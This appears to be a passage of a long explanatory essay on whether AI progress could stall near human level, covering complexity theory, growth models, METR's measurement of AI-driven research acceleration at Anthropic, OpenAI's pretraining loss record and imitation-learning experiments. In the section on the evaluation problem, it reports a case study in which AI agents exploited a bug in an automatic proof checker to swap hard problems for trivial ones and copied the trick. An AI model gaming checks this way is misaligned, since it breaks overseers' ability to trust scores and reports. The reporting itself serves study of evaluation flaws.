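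This makes no search easier in practice. If the hidden constant were 1, the fraction multiplying *n* would be about 0.71 for a million variables and 0.36 for 10¹⁰⁰. Dias and Lima calculate that if the constant were 3, the guarantee would beat trying every setting only above about 10¹²⁶ variables, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Szeider found that the better of OpenAI's two algorithms tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and rules. For algorithms of Anthropic's type, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) puts the minimum size for any gain on general 3-SAT at about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

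The consequences for theory are larger, but most of the old results survive in a weaker form. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which dates from 1990. It rules out any algorithm that solves satisfiability puzzles of length *L* in time

$$2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$$

for any fixed ε above zero, and the new algorithms are too slow to contradict it. In planar 3-SAT, where the links between rules and variables can be drawn on paper without crossing, ETH ruled out algorithms whose exponent grows more slowly than the square root of *n*. The older hypothesis still rules out an exponent of *n* to the power of 0.49, or any other power below a half.

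Some other problems do gain new algorithms. Vertex Cover, the problem of finding a small set of points that touches every link in a network, now has one that takes less than exponential time. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) reports no such gain for several related problems whose solutions must be connected. Fortnow points out that the travelling salesman problem gets no new algorithm either, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

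The refutation does weaken one kind of evidence for intractability, which is that experts have searched for a faster algorithm and failed. They had looked for decades, and many took their failure as a sign that none existed. Gasarch's first reason for thinking that P and NP differ is of this kind, though his second is not. Similarly, if human researchers tried for twenty years to design something better than a human-level mind and failed, that would be rather weak evidence that machines couldn't do it.

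### A theorem about learning human behaviour

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, present a formal result about learning to behave like a person. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who attempts this with perfect data on how people behave and any machine-learning method, including ones not yet invented. They argue that her task is intractable even under these ideal conditions. Designing a better mind is a different task, and nobody has proved that it is intractable.

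They call it AI-by-Learning. Dr Ingenia can draw samples from a distribution *D*, each of them a situation *s* paired with a human behaviour *b*. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than a given length *K*, that satisfies

$$\Pr_{s \sim D_n}[A(s) \in B_s] \ \ge\ \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

Here *n* is the size of the description of a situation *s*, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *Bₛ* is the set of behaviours appropriate in *s*. The fraction is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is appropriate. The program only has to beat this by a small margin, ε(*n*), which may shrink as situations get larger, but no faster than polynomially. Her method doesn't have to succeed every time. The bar is very low, so at first sight the result looks strong.

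The "Ingenia Theorem" states that AI-by-Learning is intractable. The proof starts from Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem complexity theorists already knew to be intractable. The solver gets samples (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of bits and *y* is a single bit. It is promised that one of two cases holds and has to say which: either some short, efficient program predicts *y* from *x* perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss.

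Suppose somebody had an efficient method for AI-by-Learning. They could call each *x* a situation and each *y* a behaviour, run the method, and test the resulting program on new samples. The method should find a program that beats chance after a reasonable number of attempts if a perfect predictor exists, but it can't if no predictor exists. It would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently. That is supposed to be impossible, so an efficient method for AI-by-Learning should be impossible too.

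Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found a gap in this proof. According to his paper *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), *D* is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of the task, but in the proof it can be any distribution that an efficient program could sample from. A method that learns human behaviour might therefore be useless on the artificial samples in Perfect-vs-Chance, and so fail to solve that problem.

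If *D* can be anything, the theorem shows that no method can learn every efficiently computable pattern from examples. Specialists have known this since the 1980s, and cryptographers depend on patterns that are hard to learn. If *D* is human behaviour, nobody has shown that it contains these hard cases. Guerzhoy illustrates this with image recognition. Applied to labels for photographs instead of human behaviour, the same reasoning would prove that computers can't learn to classify the images in ImageNet, a standard collection, though they have done so for years. It would even prove that they can't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

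Guerzhoy doubts that the argument can be repaired in the obvious way, by pointing out that people can carry out hard algorithms and so some human behaviour must be unlearnable. People can't do much in their heads, and when they write down their intermediate steps, a machine can learn from the steps as well as the answers. Hiding information can easily make a task unlearnable, as when a machine must predict messages encrypted with a secret key, but then the result isn't interesting.

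Van Rooij and colleagues attach some importance to the fact that *D* isn't completely arbitrary, since a program must be able to sample from it efficiently. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction still allows endless patterns that no person would produce. He also says he hasn't proved that learning human behaviour is feasible. Van Rooij and Guest still cited the theorem in 2026 to support their view that AI systems can't realistically approximate human cognition across domains.

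Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof. The practical evidence also fits poorly with the theorem, because language models predict what people will write next far better than chance, which is all the formal definition requires. The theorem does concern how the computation required grows as situations get larger without limit, and existing models handle only a limited range. But a limit that appears only in situations larger than any person meets wouldn't prevent human-level AI.

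Even a correct proof would give little support to option A iii. It would imply that machines can't reach human level by learning from human behaviour, but Broderick's stall starts after they reach it. The proof also wouldn't apply to machines that learn in other ways, such as by trial and error against a program that checks proofs.

### Do better minds get exponentially harder to design?

The informal argument is closer to what Broderick had in mind. Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, made it in blog posts in 2014. He argued that designing a mind twice as capable is probably much more than twice as hard, so each round of an AI's self-improvement may be slower than the last. He also pointed out that companies such as Intel already combine thousands of engineers with powerful computers to design better computers, without causing an intelligence explosion.

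Suppose that designing a mind of level *n* takes *c*ⁿ units of work, as in the chess formula. Ten times the work then adds 1/log₁₀ *c* levels, which is one level if *c* is 10 and a third of a level if *c* is 1,000. How much that matters depends on what a level is, and intelligence has no natural unit. If each level means ten more points on some test, exponential difficulty could severely limit progress. But if each level means a mind that does ten times as much research, and *c* is also 10, difficulty grows only in proportion to ability. The claim that minds get exponentially harder to design is too vague to test until somebody fixes the scale.

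Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied to arguments of this kind in his essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*. He accepts that many problems get exponentially harder, but he thinks that concluding from this that AI will be weak requires too many other assumptions.

One assumption behind the claim is that AI has to solve the hard problems exactly. Often a very good approximation is enough, or the AI can solve an easier problem that serves the same purpose. For a delivery company, a program that finds routes within a few per cent of the shortest length may be nearly as valuable as one that finds the shortest.

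Another assumption is that people and machines are about equally efficient. Complexity theory ignores constant factors, so two solvers can face the same exponential growth while one is a million times faster. In chess, that speedup adds only 4 levels of search, but Branwen argues that small advantages in ability can have large effects on results, especially in competition. A chess player who sees slightly further than every opponent wins most games, and a trader who is slightly better than the market can become very rich.

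Complexity also constrains people. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) gives an example from proof search. For many statements in arithmetic, no procedure can work out in advance how complicated a use of mathematical induction the proof will need, and programs that search for proofs seem to face this difficulty as much as mathematicians do. If so, it can't explain why machines would stop at the human level in particular. The paper also held that the programs of the time lacked the less mechanical reasoning mathematicians use to find the right step, but this is hard to maintain about systems that refuted ETH.

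Branwen argues persuasively against the claim that complexity theory keeps AI from being much more powerful than people. His argument is less persuasive against Broderick's version, because several of the advantages Branwen lists could belong to minds that are no better than human minds but are faster, cheaper or more numerous. He shows that complexity doesn't prevent better designs, but not that researchers will find them.

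Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist, questioned whether a higher kind of mind exists. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), he compared the idea of beings as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs to the idea of computers as far beyond ordinary computers as those are beyond the simplest machines. The second idea is wrong because, above a modest threshold, every computer can simulate every other, given enough time and memory. If the same is true of minds, a superintelligence would be like a very fast person, and people could follow its history only in "extreme slow motion".

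This is a good argument against minds that are incomprehensible in principle. But the slowdown can be so large that the principle hardly matters. A person with pencil and paper could in theory do all of a large language model's calculations, but would need far longer than a lifetime to get one word. Algorithms that take *n*³ and 2ⁿ steps also differ only in speed, yet at a billion steps per second, a problem of size 100 takes a millisecond with the first and 40 trillion years with the second. A mind with better methods could be superior in quality for all practical purposes, even if a slower mind could eventually retrace everything it did.

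### Local peaks

On the other reading of the murky search space, the search can stall even if the effort it requires doesn't explode. We can picture every possible design for a mind as a point on a landscape, with better designs higher up. A design is on a local peak if every small change makes it worse, even though higher peaks exist elsewhere. If minds like ours are on such a peak, anyone who tries to improve them in small steps will get stuck.

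Evolution gets stuck like this because every intermediate form has to survive and reproduce. The human eye has its nerve fibres in front of the light-sensitive cells, and they leave the eye through a hole that causes a blind spot. An octopus's fibres are behind the cells, so it has no blind spot. Our lineage can't easily switch to the better arrangement, since a half-rewired eye would be worse than either.

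But evolution selects for reproductive success, not intelligence. A brain could be at a local optimum for reproductive success even if small changes would still make it more intelligent. The genetic variation that selection has left unused suggests that this is the case, at least within the normal range of ability.

Local peaks may also be rare in complicated designs. Imagine a design with 1,000 features that can each be changed separately, and suppose that 99% of the possible changes would make it worse. If the effects are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are harmful is

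$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

or about 1 in 23,000. Independence is a generous assumption, since the parts of a mind depend on each other, and a designer who has already made the easy improvements will find fewer left. Still, a design with many adjustable features has many possible ways up.

If every change made on its own did make things worse, the designer would have to make several at once, and the search would again grow exponentially. There are about 500,000 ways to choose two features out of 1,000, some 8 trillion ways to choose five, and about 3 × 10²³ ways to choose ten. Testing them blindly soon becomes impossible, but a designer with a theory of how the parts work together can use it to pick out the few combinations worth trying.

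Designers can also leave a peak in ways that evolution can't. They can start again from a different design, copy a part from something unrelated, or keep working on a design that is worse than its rivals in the hope that it will overtake them. Neural networks trailed other methods of image recognition for many years, but a small group of researchers kept improving them until they clearly outperformed those methods in 2012. Commercial pressure makes this harder, since a company that has to sell its next model may not be able to afford one that is worse, and so an industry can get stuck on a peak even when its researchers know how to leave it.

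The evidence suggests that current AI is not on a local peak, where small changes would no longer help. Genewein and colleagues report that the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms comes mostly from many small improvements, with relatively little from breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. But that gain is mostly a reduction in the compute AI needs to reach a level of performance it had already reached. A design could keep needing less compute while its best performance stayed the same, so the gain is weaker evidence about whether small changes will keep improving AI beyond human level.

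## Growth models: when diminishing returns stop progress

If AI systems take over improving AI software, each improvement also adds to the research workforce, because the same chips can run more copies of more efficient software. But the remaining improvements may get harder to find. Economists have an equation for comparing these two effects.

### The equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 to describe technology in general. The philosopher Toby Ord explains how later researchers adapted it to AI (Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work it does for each unit of computing, and let *L* be the amount of research labour. Then

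$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers working in parallel and duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling the software's efficiency halves the percentage rate at which the same researchers improve it.

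Once AI can do research as well as people, the labour supply is the amount of computing, *C*, multiplied by *A*. Putting *L* = *CA* into the equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

With *C* fixed, the growth of *A* depends on its exponent. If λ is 0.6, the exponent is 0.6 when β is 1 and 1.2 when β is 0.4. The table shows *A* over time in each case, starting at 1 with an initial growth rate of 100% a year.

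| Years | *A* when β = 1 (exponent 0.6) | *A* when β = 0.4 (exponent 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 13 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 98 |
| 4 | 11 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 16 | infinite |
| 10 | 56 | |
| 100 | about 10,800 | |

In the first case each doubling takes 32% longer than the one before. In the second it takes 13% less time, so infinitely many doublings fit into five years. The border between the two is an exponent of exactly 1, which gives exponential growth and occurs when λ equals β. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The usual view is that the equation fits for a while, until something it leaves out becomes dominant.

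Even in the slow case, progress never stops, and *A* is still growing by more than 2% a year after a century. With a much larger β, growth would be so slow that people living through it would reasonably call it a stall. If β were 10.6, for example, the first doubling would take about a century and the second about 105,000 years. But that would take extremely steep diminishing returns, and Ord points out that the lack of any ceiling is just a by-product of the equation's simple form.

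The equation also gives no reason for progress to stop at human level in particular. Doubling *A* has the same proportional effect on the difficulty of research at every level of *A*. Human level matters only because AI can then replace human researchers, which speeds up growth. Option A iii, Broderick's stall at human level, therefore requires something the standard model doesn't contain.

*A* could still grow explosively if AI stalls at human level. *A* measures how cheaply AI does research, so a huge *A* could mean an enormous number of researchers who are no cleverer than people. Ord calls this a labour explosion and treats the model as a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. In Broderick's scenario, they try this and fail.

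### Adding a ceiling

The simplest way to make growth stop is to add a limiting term. In logistic growth,

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA\left(1 - \frac{A}{K}\right)$$

where *K* is the ceiling. Growth is almost exponential while *A* is small, half as fast as it would otherwise be when *A* reaches half of *K*, and zero at *K*. Ord notes that a similar term can end growth that is faster than exponential.

Such a ceiling is hard to detect early. Suppose the explosive case in the table has a ceiling of 1,000, with the same damping factor, 1 − *A*/*K*. When *A* is 10, the ceiling slows growth by only 1%, which is too little to measure. Yet without the damping, *A* would reach 1,000 less than two years later.

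Ord lists several places where the ceiling might be:

- Intelligence itself has limits, since even an ideal reasoner needs experiments and can't predict chaotic systems.
- The resources within reach are limited. The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars.
- The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may be far worse than the best use of the same computing power.
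- Training data may lack the knowledge that some skills require.
- The AI that starts the process may have limitations that stop it earlier than any of these.

The limits on resources and chips seem to be well above human level, because a large data centre can already do many brains' worth of computing. Limits in neural networks, in data or in the starting AI could be much lower. A limit in the starting AI is similar to Broderick's murky search space. Ord doesn't estimate any of these limits.

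### How long each round takes

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but researchers improve AI in rounds, designing and training one system and then using it to design the next. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. He proves that however large the improvement per round, *A* cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Otherwise, only a finite number of rounds fit into that time, and their finite gains add up to a finite total.

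In 1985, the early AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described what would happen if computers doubled in speed every two years and AIs running on them did the research. The first doubling would take two years, the second would take one because the AIs would then run twice as fast, and the third would take six months. The speed would become infinite after four years.

Suppose that no round can take less than a month. The first five doublings take just under four years, as before, but after that the speed doubles every month. This is ordinary exponential growth, though by a factor of about 4,000 a year.

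Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is likely. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but those tools are a small part of the whole system, and the gains from improving them would soon run out. He thinks growth could plausibly accelerate as AI took over work from people, then settle into a fast exponential, and eventually level off.

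This makes a literal mathematical singularity much less likely, but it does little to prevent a Spike, which doesn't require anything to become infinite. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times faster. The shape of the curve wouldn't change, but the world would get a decade of progress every year.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the claim that self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He gives five reasons. First, the claim is extraordinary, and its supporters haven't supplied the extraordinary evidence it needs. Second, good ideas get harder to find. Third, a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. Fourth, resources and physical laws limit growth. Fifth, intelligence seems to grow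 much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

He also answers two philosophers who defend the claim. David Chalmers had argued that more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent machines, citing the gap between Alan Turing, who designed a computer, and the average person, who did not. Thorstad raises two objections that both seem right. He says that this is one example from the very beginning of the field, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, and that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but worse at designing computers.

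Nick Bostrom's more mathematical argument set the rate of improvement in AI equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of doing so. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence, *I*, and difficulty falls as 1/*I*, the rate of improvement is proportional to *I*². Jones's equation can't produce an exponent of 2 with computing fixed, because λ is at most 1 and β is above zero. Bostrom inferred the falling difficulty from the history of computing, assuming that computers had doubled in power every 18 months with roughly constant effort.

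Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad also cites drug research, where a billion dollars, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. He argues that AIs doing research would run into the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems and not from whoever is working on them.

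This is good evidence that β is above zero. But growth explodes whenever β is smaller than λ, and the chip figures suggest that it is much smaller. A doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes about 21.5 doublings, or a factor of 3 million. For steady growth, $L^{\lambda}$ has to rise in proportion to $A^{\beta}$, so

$$\frac{\beta}{\lambda} = \frac{\ln 18}{\ln 3{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.19$$

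Chip development is the best-known example of declining research productivity, but it does surprisingly little to support a stall. Ideas for better chips got harder to find so slowly that progress would have exploded if the number of researchers had grown in proportion to the number of transistors. The number of human researchers couldn't grow that fast, and even automated researchers would have had to wait for factories.

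For AI software, the same calculation gives a much less certain answer. Software efficiency has grown about threefold a year, so β is smaller than λ if research effort has grown more slowly than that. If effort has grown in line with spending on computing hardware, which Genewein and colleagues put at 2.5-fold a year, β/λ is 0.83. If it has grown with the amount of computing itself, about 3.75-fold a year, β/λ is 1.2, or 0.74 with their higher estimate of software progress, sixfold a year. Both are crude measures of research effort, and the resulting ratios fall on both sides of the border between the table's two columns.

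Experiments complicate matters further. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which computing for experiments matters about as much as labour. Only the labour then grows with *A*, so the exponent becomes

$$1 + \frac{\lambda}{2} - \beta$$

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, this is 0.9, and progress in the table's explosive case slows instead. This expresses Thorstad's bottleneck mathematically. It probably overstates the bottleneck, because more efficient software also lets experiments run on less compute.

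Thorstad's arguments are strongest against the idea that growth will stay explosive through many orders of magnitude, and give much less support to a stall at human level. He is willing to assume that AI approaches human intelligence, and he concedes that falling research productivity may not be a severe obstacle to going "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Genewein and colleagues agree with him that sustained hyperbolic growth (the table's last column) is a strong assumption. They expect such growth to turn into an S-curve eventually, but say nobody knows when.

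### Measures that flatten by themselves

Thorstad's last reason depends on how one measures intelligence. He cites a survey that found exponential increases in computing had produced only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold in 50 years, and he thinks it would be absurd to say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

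Ord responds to the chess example by arguing that chess ratings are logarithmic. A player who gains 400 points has ten times better odds against any given opponent, so steady gains in rating mean exponential gains in odds. Neither scale is the correct one. Similarly, effective computing power that grows tenfold a year is ten billion times greater after a decade, which is ten equal steps on a logarithmic scale.

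Charts with a logarithmic computing axis can also make progress look better than it is. A straight line on such a chart means that each further gain of the same size takes many times more computing than the last, as Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out.

Thorstad asked for a plausible measure that shows exponential growth. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, has since produced one. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes people. This horizon has grown exponentially or perhaps faster. But Ord warns that it would become infinite if an AI stopped making mistakes on the kinds of computer task in the test, and such an AI might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

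Other measures have a maximum score, and *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) uses one of them to argue that AI is running into diminishing returns. The best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, rose by 16.1 percentage points in 2021 but only 3.6 in 2025. Meanwhile, annual spending on research and development grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion.

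Nobody can score more than 100% on an exam, so the gains had to shrink. Suppose one model improves on its predecessor's score of 44% by 16.1 points, and a later one improves on 88% by 3.6 points. The first removes 29% of its predecessor's errors and the second removes 30%. The gain in points has shrunk by more than three quarters, even though the share of errors removed hasn't fallen. The last few points may be impossible to get if some of the official answers are wrong.

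When AI scores on a test approach 100%, the test can measure little further progress, so researchers need harder questions to find out whether AI is slowing. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks on a scale with no maximum score. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before, while gains on MMLU were shrinking. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without "reasoning" training, which teaches a model to work through a problem before answering.

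Not all the evidence shows acceleration. Epoch AI checked four measures, and one of them, based on a coding test called WeirdML, showed progress at a steady rate. That test allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. The index's scale also depends on modelling choices, so progress that is twice as fast on the index doesn't necessarily mean that intelligence is improving twice as fast. El Louadi may well be right that each advance takes more resources than the last, but the MMLU scores are very poor evidence for it.

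### Acceleration at Anthropic

El Louadi also wrote in November 2025 that no AI had ever shown sustained self-improvement. A year later, researchers had evidence that AI was substantially accelerating its own development, though people were still in charge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how fast the company's models were improving. The team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and its evidence included internal benchmark results, staffing data and about 15 interviews.

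METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the speed-up was 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

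*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the result. METR also found no strong diminishing returns and no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

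Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, estimated how much faster the research itself must have become. Genewein and colleagues attribute only 45% of the growth in effective computing power to better software, so doubling that growth through software alone requires software progress to be about 3.2 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. She raises the estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

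On these numbers, ten times the research labour produces only twice the progress. Progress is still accelerating despite these steeply diminishing returns, which is possible as long as AI adds labour fast enough. If AI's help stopped growing, Cotra's reasoning implies that the pace would gradually fall, because each new idea would take more work than the last. Progress would stop only if some further limit applied.

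The acceleration could be a one-off. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models had a similar twofold speed-up in 2024, when reasoning training arrived and AI agents were too weak to help much with research. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that the data also fit a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before.

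A one-off gain should leave Anthropic's models improving at a new, steady rate, whereas self-improvement should make the rate keep rising. One year of data is too little to tell which is happening.

METR's result is good evidence that AI had not stalled on well-specified tasks by October 2026, but it can't show how far away a ceiling is. In the logistic model, a system a fifth of the way to its ceiling grows only 20% more slowly than it would without a ceiling, which is too small a difference to detect in an estimate that ranges from 1.5 to 2.8. Ord argues more generally that measurements over a limited range can't settle whether growth will explode, because that depends on the returns at every higher level.

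The result also provides little evidence about tasks without clear answers. Ord thinks that even unlimited effective computing power might not make AI better than people at work that can't be scored automatically, because so much recent progress has come from training on verifiable tasks. AI could therefore keep improving faster on benchmarks while approaching a ceiling in judgement or taste. This is probably the most plausible form of option A iii that the growth models don't rule out.

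### OpenAI's loss record

The other important measurement of 2026 comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published how well OpenAI's successive models do this. The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, one looks up the probability that the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next, takes the negative logarithm, and averages:

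$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

OpenAI tested its models on its own computer code, which it had kept out of their training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss (lower is better) was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the models gave to the correct next fragment therefore rose from 37% to 40% to 47%. Remarkably, these modest-looking gains in prediction accompanied large gains in ability.

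*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. This is strong evidence that pretraining had not already reached its limit.

The chart is weaker evidence that AI is now improving itself seven times faster. Raschka notes that it doesn't show how much computing went into each model, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from OpenAI using more of it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep line mostly shows OpenAI catching up, and it should flatten once OpenAI has applied that research.

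The broader capability indices don't show a matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they benefit from writing longer outputs. A model that better predicts the next fragment of text may not gain proportionately more from a long chain of reasoning.

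Loss also doesn't measure what happens after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that, among models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed loss rises about half as fast as the capability of the best models overall. A halt in pretraining would therefore slow AI considerably without stopping it, at least until the later stages reached their own limits.

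The loss curve has a floor. If the loss kept falling by 0.156 a year, it would go from 0.76 to zero in about five years, but a loss of zero would mean predicting every fragment of a programmer's code with complete certainty, and nobody's code is that predictable. The curve will have to flatten well before then, and it will be impossible to tell from the flattening alone whether the models have stopped getting better or have learned nearly everything about the code that anyone could predict.

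## Training experiments: does learning from people cap AI at human level?

Complexity theory and the growth models give no particular reason to expect AI to stop at human level, but the way companies train language models might give one. Pretraining uses text that people wrote, so a model learns human concepts and human mistakes, and it has no examples better than the best human writing. If it learned only to imitate, its ability might level off near that of the people it imitates.

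Predicting text can be harder than writing it, though. A chemist can read a result off an instrument, but a model has to have learned some chemistry to predict it. Predicting human text perfectly would take far more than human ability. No model comes close to that, so experiments are needed to find out where the ability gained from imitation levels off in practice.

### Three proposed limits

Genewein and colleagues describe three bottlenecks that could come from learning this way, and a possible way round each.

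The "data wall" is the point where suitable training data runs out. Models are growing faster than the supply of new text, and by one estimate high-quality text will run out later this decade. But a model can use extra computing on a problem and keep its better answers as training data for the next model. Simulations and conversations with users provide more data. Genewein and colleagues think a shortage of data may slow AI without stopping it. A shortage would also be an odd explanation for a stall at human level, since progress from pretraining would stop at whatever level the models had reached when the text ran out.

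The "abstraction barrier" is more closely tied to human level. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, argues that computation alone can't discover basic new concepts, because somebody has to experience the physical world and turn it into symbols first. The report's example is a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but containing only the science known before Newton. Such a model seems highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity. Genewein and colleagues reply that even if individual systems stall here, large groups of them might not, and systems that learn by interacting with the world might get past the barrier directly.

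The thought experiment is less damaging than it looks, because nobody before Newton worked out general relativity either. People needed more than two centuries after him, as well as new mathematics and new measurements. A fair test would give the model instruments and a long time to keep learning. There is still good reason to doubt that current models would pass, since they mostly stop learning when their training ends.

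The "evaluation problem" is that training needs a measure of success, and nobody has a good one for general ability beyond the human level. With a flawed measure, training can raise the score without raising the ability. In one case study, AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Genewein and colleagues suggest using AI to write new tests and watch for cheating, but they consider the general problem unsolved.

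### Chess models that beat their teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used chess in *Transcendence* to show that the simplest version of the imitation argument is wrong. They took about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1,000, up to 1,300 and up to 1,500. Each model had 50 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and learned only to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without ever seeing a board or the rules. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths. A model lost a game if it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

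The model trained on players rated up to 1,000 played at about 1,450. The usual rating formula makes it about a 13-to-1 favorite against the best of those players. The model trained on players rated up to 1,300 reached about 1,500, but the one trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass the players it learned from.

The improvement depended on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, a model plays each move as often as it expects its teachers to. If there are *k* equally represented players and player *i* has an average result of *Rᵢ*, a perfect imitator's average result is

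$$R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i \ \le\ \max_i R_i$$

so it can't beat the best of them. Near a temperature of zero, the model always plays the move it considers most likely, which amounts to taking a vote. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and the rest divide equally among six bad ones. An imitator at temperature 1 finds the best move 40% of the time, but the vote finds it every time.

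In the real games, the difference was smaller. Lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%, and it increased the average chance of winning by about two percentage points. Most of that gain came from a few positions where the model avoided a serious blunder.

Voting works only if people make different mistakes. If 50% of the players make the same mistake, it wins the vote every time. Zhang and colleagues measured less variety in the 1,500 model's training games and think this is why it failed, since stronger players choose more similar moves. But none of the models got far beyond 1,500, so it's also possible that a model this small can't play much better without the board position as input.

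Human experts probably share many of their mistakes, because they learned from the same books and teachers. Averaging could produce a model somewhat better than any individual expert, but it would not remove these shared errors. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point and say that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

### Models trained on their own output

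If human text runs out, companies could train models on text that other models wrote. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence from Shumailov and colleagues (2024) that doing this naively makes performance level off or decline. Shumailov's team fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new training set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The models got steadily worse, but only slightly if each generation also trained on a tenth of the original articles.

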